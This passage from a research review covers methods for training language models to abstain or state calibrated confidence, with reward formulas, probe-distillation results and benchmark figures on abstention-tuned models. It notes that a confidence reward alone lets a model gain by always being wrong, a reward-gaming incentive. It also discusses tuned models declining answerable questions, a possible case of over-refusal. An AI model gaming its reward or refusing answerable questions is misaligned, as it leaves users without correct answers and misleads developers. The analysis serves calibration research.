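GRPO adds another distortion by rescaling rewards within each group. When a group contains one answer and seven abstentions, GRPO reinforces a right answer as strongly as it discourages a wrong one, whether the penalty for being wrong is 1 or 9. The effective threshold becomes 50%, even if the developer intended 90%.

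Che and colleagues propose removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and a threshold decides afterwards which answers users see. The training reward is

a × (1 if right, 0 if wrong) + 1 − (outcome − confidence)²

where the outcome is also 1 or 0. The last term rewards accurate confidence, but it isn't enough by itself. A model that is right 40% of the time and honestly reports 40% loses 0.24 points on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% loses nothing. The bonus for right answers, a, removes this incentive to fail when it is greater than 1, and the experiments used 2.

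In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of easy questions that cleared the threshold from 47% to about 80%. It also improved accuracy. However, the confidence scores came from a probe on the model's activations, so the experiment didn't show that the model could learn to state its confidence in words.

### Teaching a model to state what its probe estimates

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, do train the model to put its confidence into words, using its own activations as the source:

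1. Train a probe to predict whether the model's answer will be right, using its activations between the reasoning and the answer.
2. Sample 20 replies to each training question and score them with the probe.
3. Replace every confidence figure in each reply with the probe's estimate, leaving the answer and the rest of the reasoning alone.
4. Discard replies whose wording contradicts the new figure, such as "definitely true" beside 35%.
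5. Fine-tune on 10,000 of the remaining replies.

The next table shows how well Qwen3-14B's stated confidence matched its accuracy after training on different labels. All the training questions came from TriviaQA, and the other tests used three other sets of factual questions.

| Source of the confidence labels | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other tests | AUROC, other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
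| Share of sampled answers that were right | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Probe, for each reply | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Probe, averaged over each question's replies | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

Measured success rates were more accurate labels for the training questions than the probe's estimates, but they produced a worse student. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they depend only on information in the model's activations. Success rates also vary for reasons the activations don't reflect, and the student can memorize that variation but can't apply it to new questions. In support of this, labels that kept the probe's ranking but used the values of the success rates reduced the error on the other tests to 0.145.

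The student also reproduces errors in its training labels. Another version was trained on how often the model repeated an answer. On the 13% of questions where this frequency was far below the probe's estimate, it understated accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the student made the same error. The probe, in contrast, was overconfident when the model gave the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question regardless of the order of the options. Its average confidence in these cases was 67%, and the student trained on its estimates was similarly overconfident.

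These students started from the pretrained base model, so repairing a current model this way would discard its other training. A version that started from the existing reasoning model kept its accuracy and had an error of 0.135 on the other tests, so it is more relevant to a repair. It learned only to state its confidence, so a developer would still have to add a threshold for abstaining.

### Evidence from models tuned to abstain

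*DeclineCraft*, as described earlier, found that abstention training moves models along the existing trade-off without improving it. Its unanswerable questions, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives, are about features added to the game Minecraft after the supplied documents were written.

On the benchmark, three models tuned to abstain, including Abstain-R1, each declined more unanswerable questions than the model it was tuned from, but also attempted fewer answerable ones. Trust-Align 3B declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 43.6% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off, declined nearly as many unanswerable questions (87.7%) but attempted far more of the answerable ones (78.7%).

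The tuned models declined questions that other models answered correctly. This doesn't prove over-refusal, because a 3-billion-parameter model might have got those questions wrong even when given the right document. Of the methods in this section, the benchmark also tested only Abstain-R1, the one whose labels don't depend on what the model knows. The result is therefore stronger evidence against abstention tuning in general than against measuring the boundary again.

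### No test after a later change

None of the five training studies reports, in its main experiments, what happens when someone changes the repaired model again:

| Method | Source of the training signal | Tested after a later change? |
|---|---|---|
| KARL | Eight fresh replies per question | No |
| Fixed reward for abstaining | Fresh replies | No |
| Abstain-R1 | Fixed labels for whether a question has an answer | No |
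| Confidence report | Whether fresh answers are right | No |
| Self-distillation from a probe | Probe scores for the model's own replies | No |

The studies offer only hints about whether learned abstention stays calibrated after further training. KARL's failed run shows that its reward can't always restore abstention after accuracy-only training. When *Abstain-R1* left unanswerable questions out of training, the model declined only 4% of the unanswerable questions in testing, compared with 52% after supervised training alone. Later reinforcement learning may have erased an abstention policy, but it is unclear from the main text whether the unanswerable examples were also removed from the supervised stage.

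A direct test would be to take a model repaired by one of these methods, fine-tune it on new subjects or quantize it, and ask it the declined questions again without the option to decline. The next step would be to repeat the short training and compare the result with that of refitting a threshold on the same number of labelled questions.
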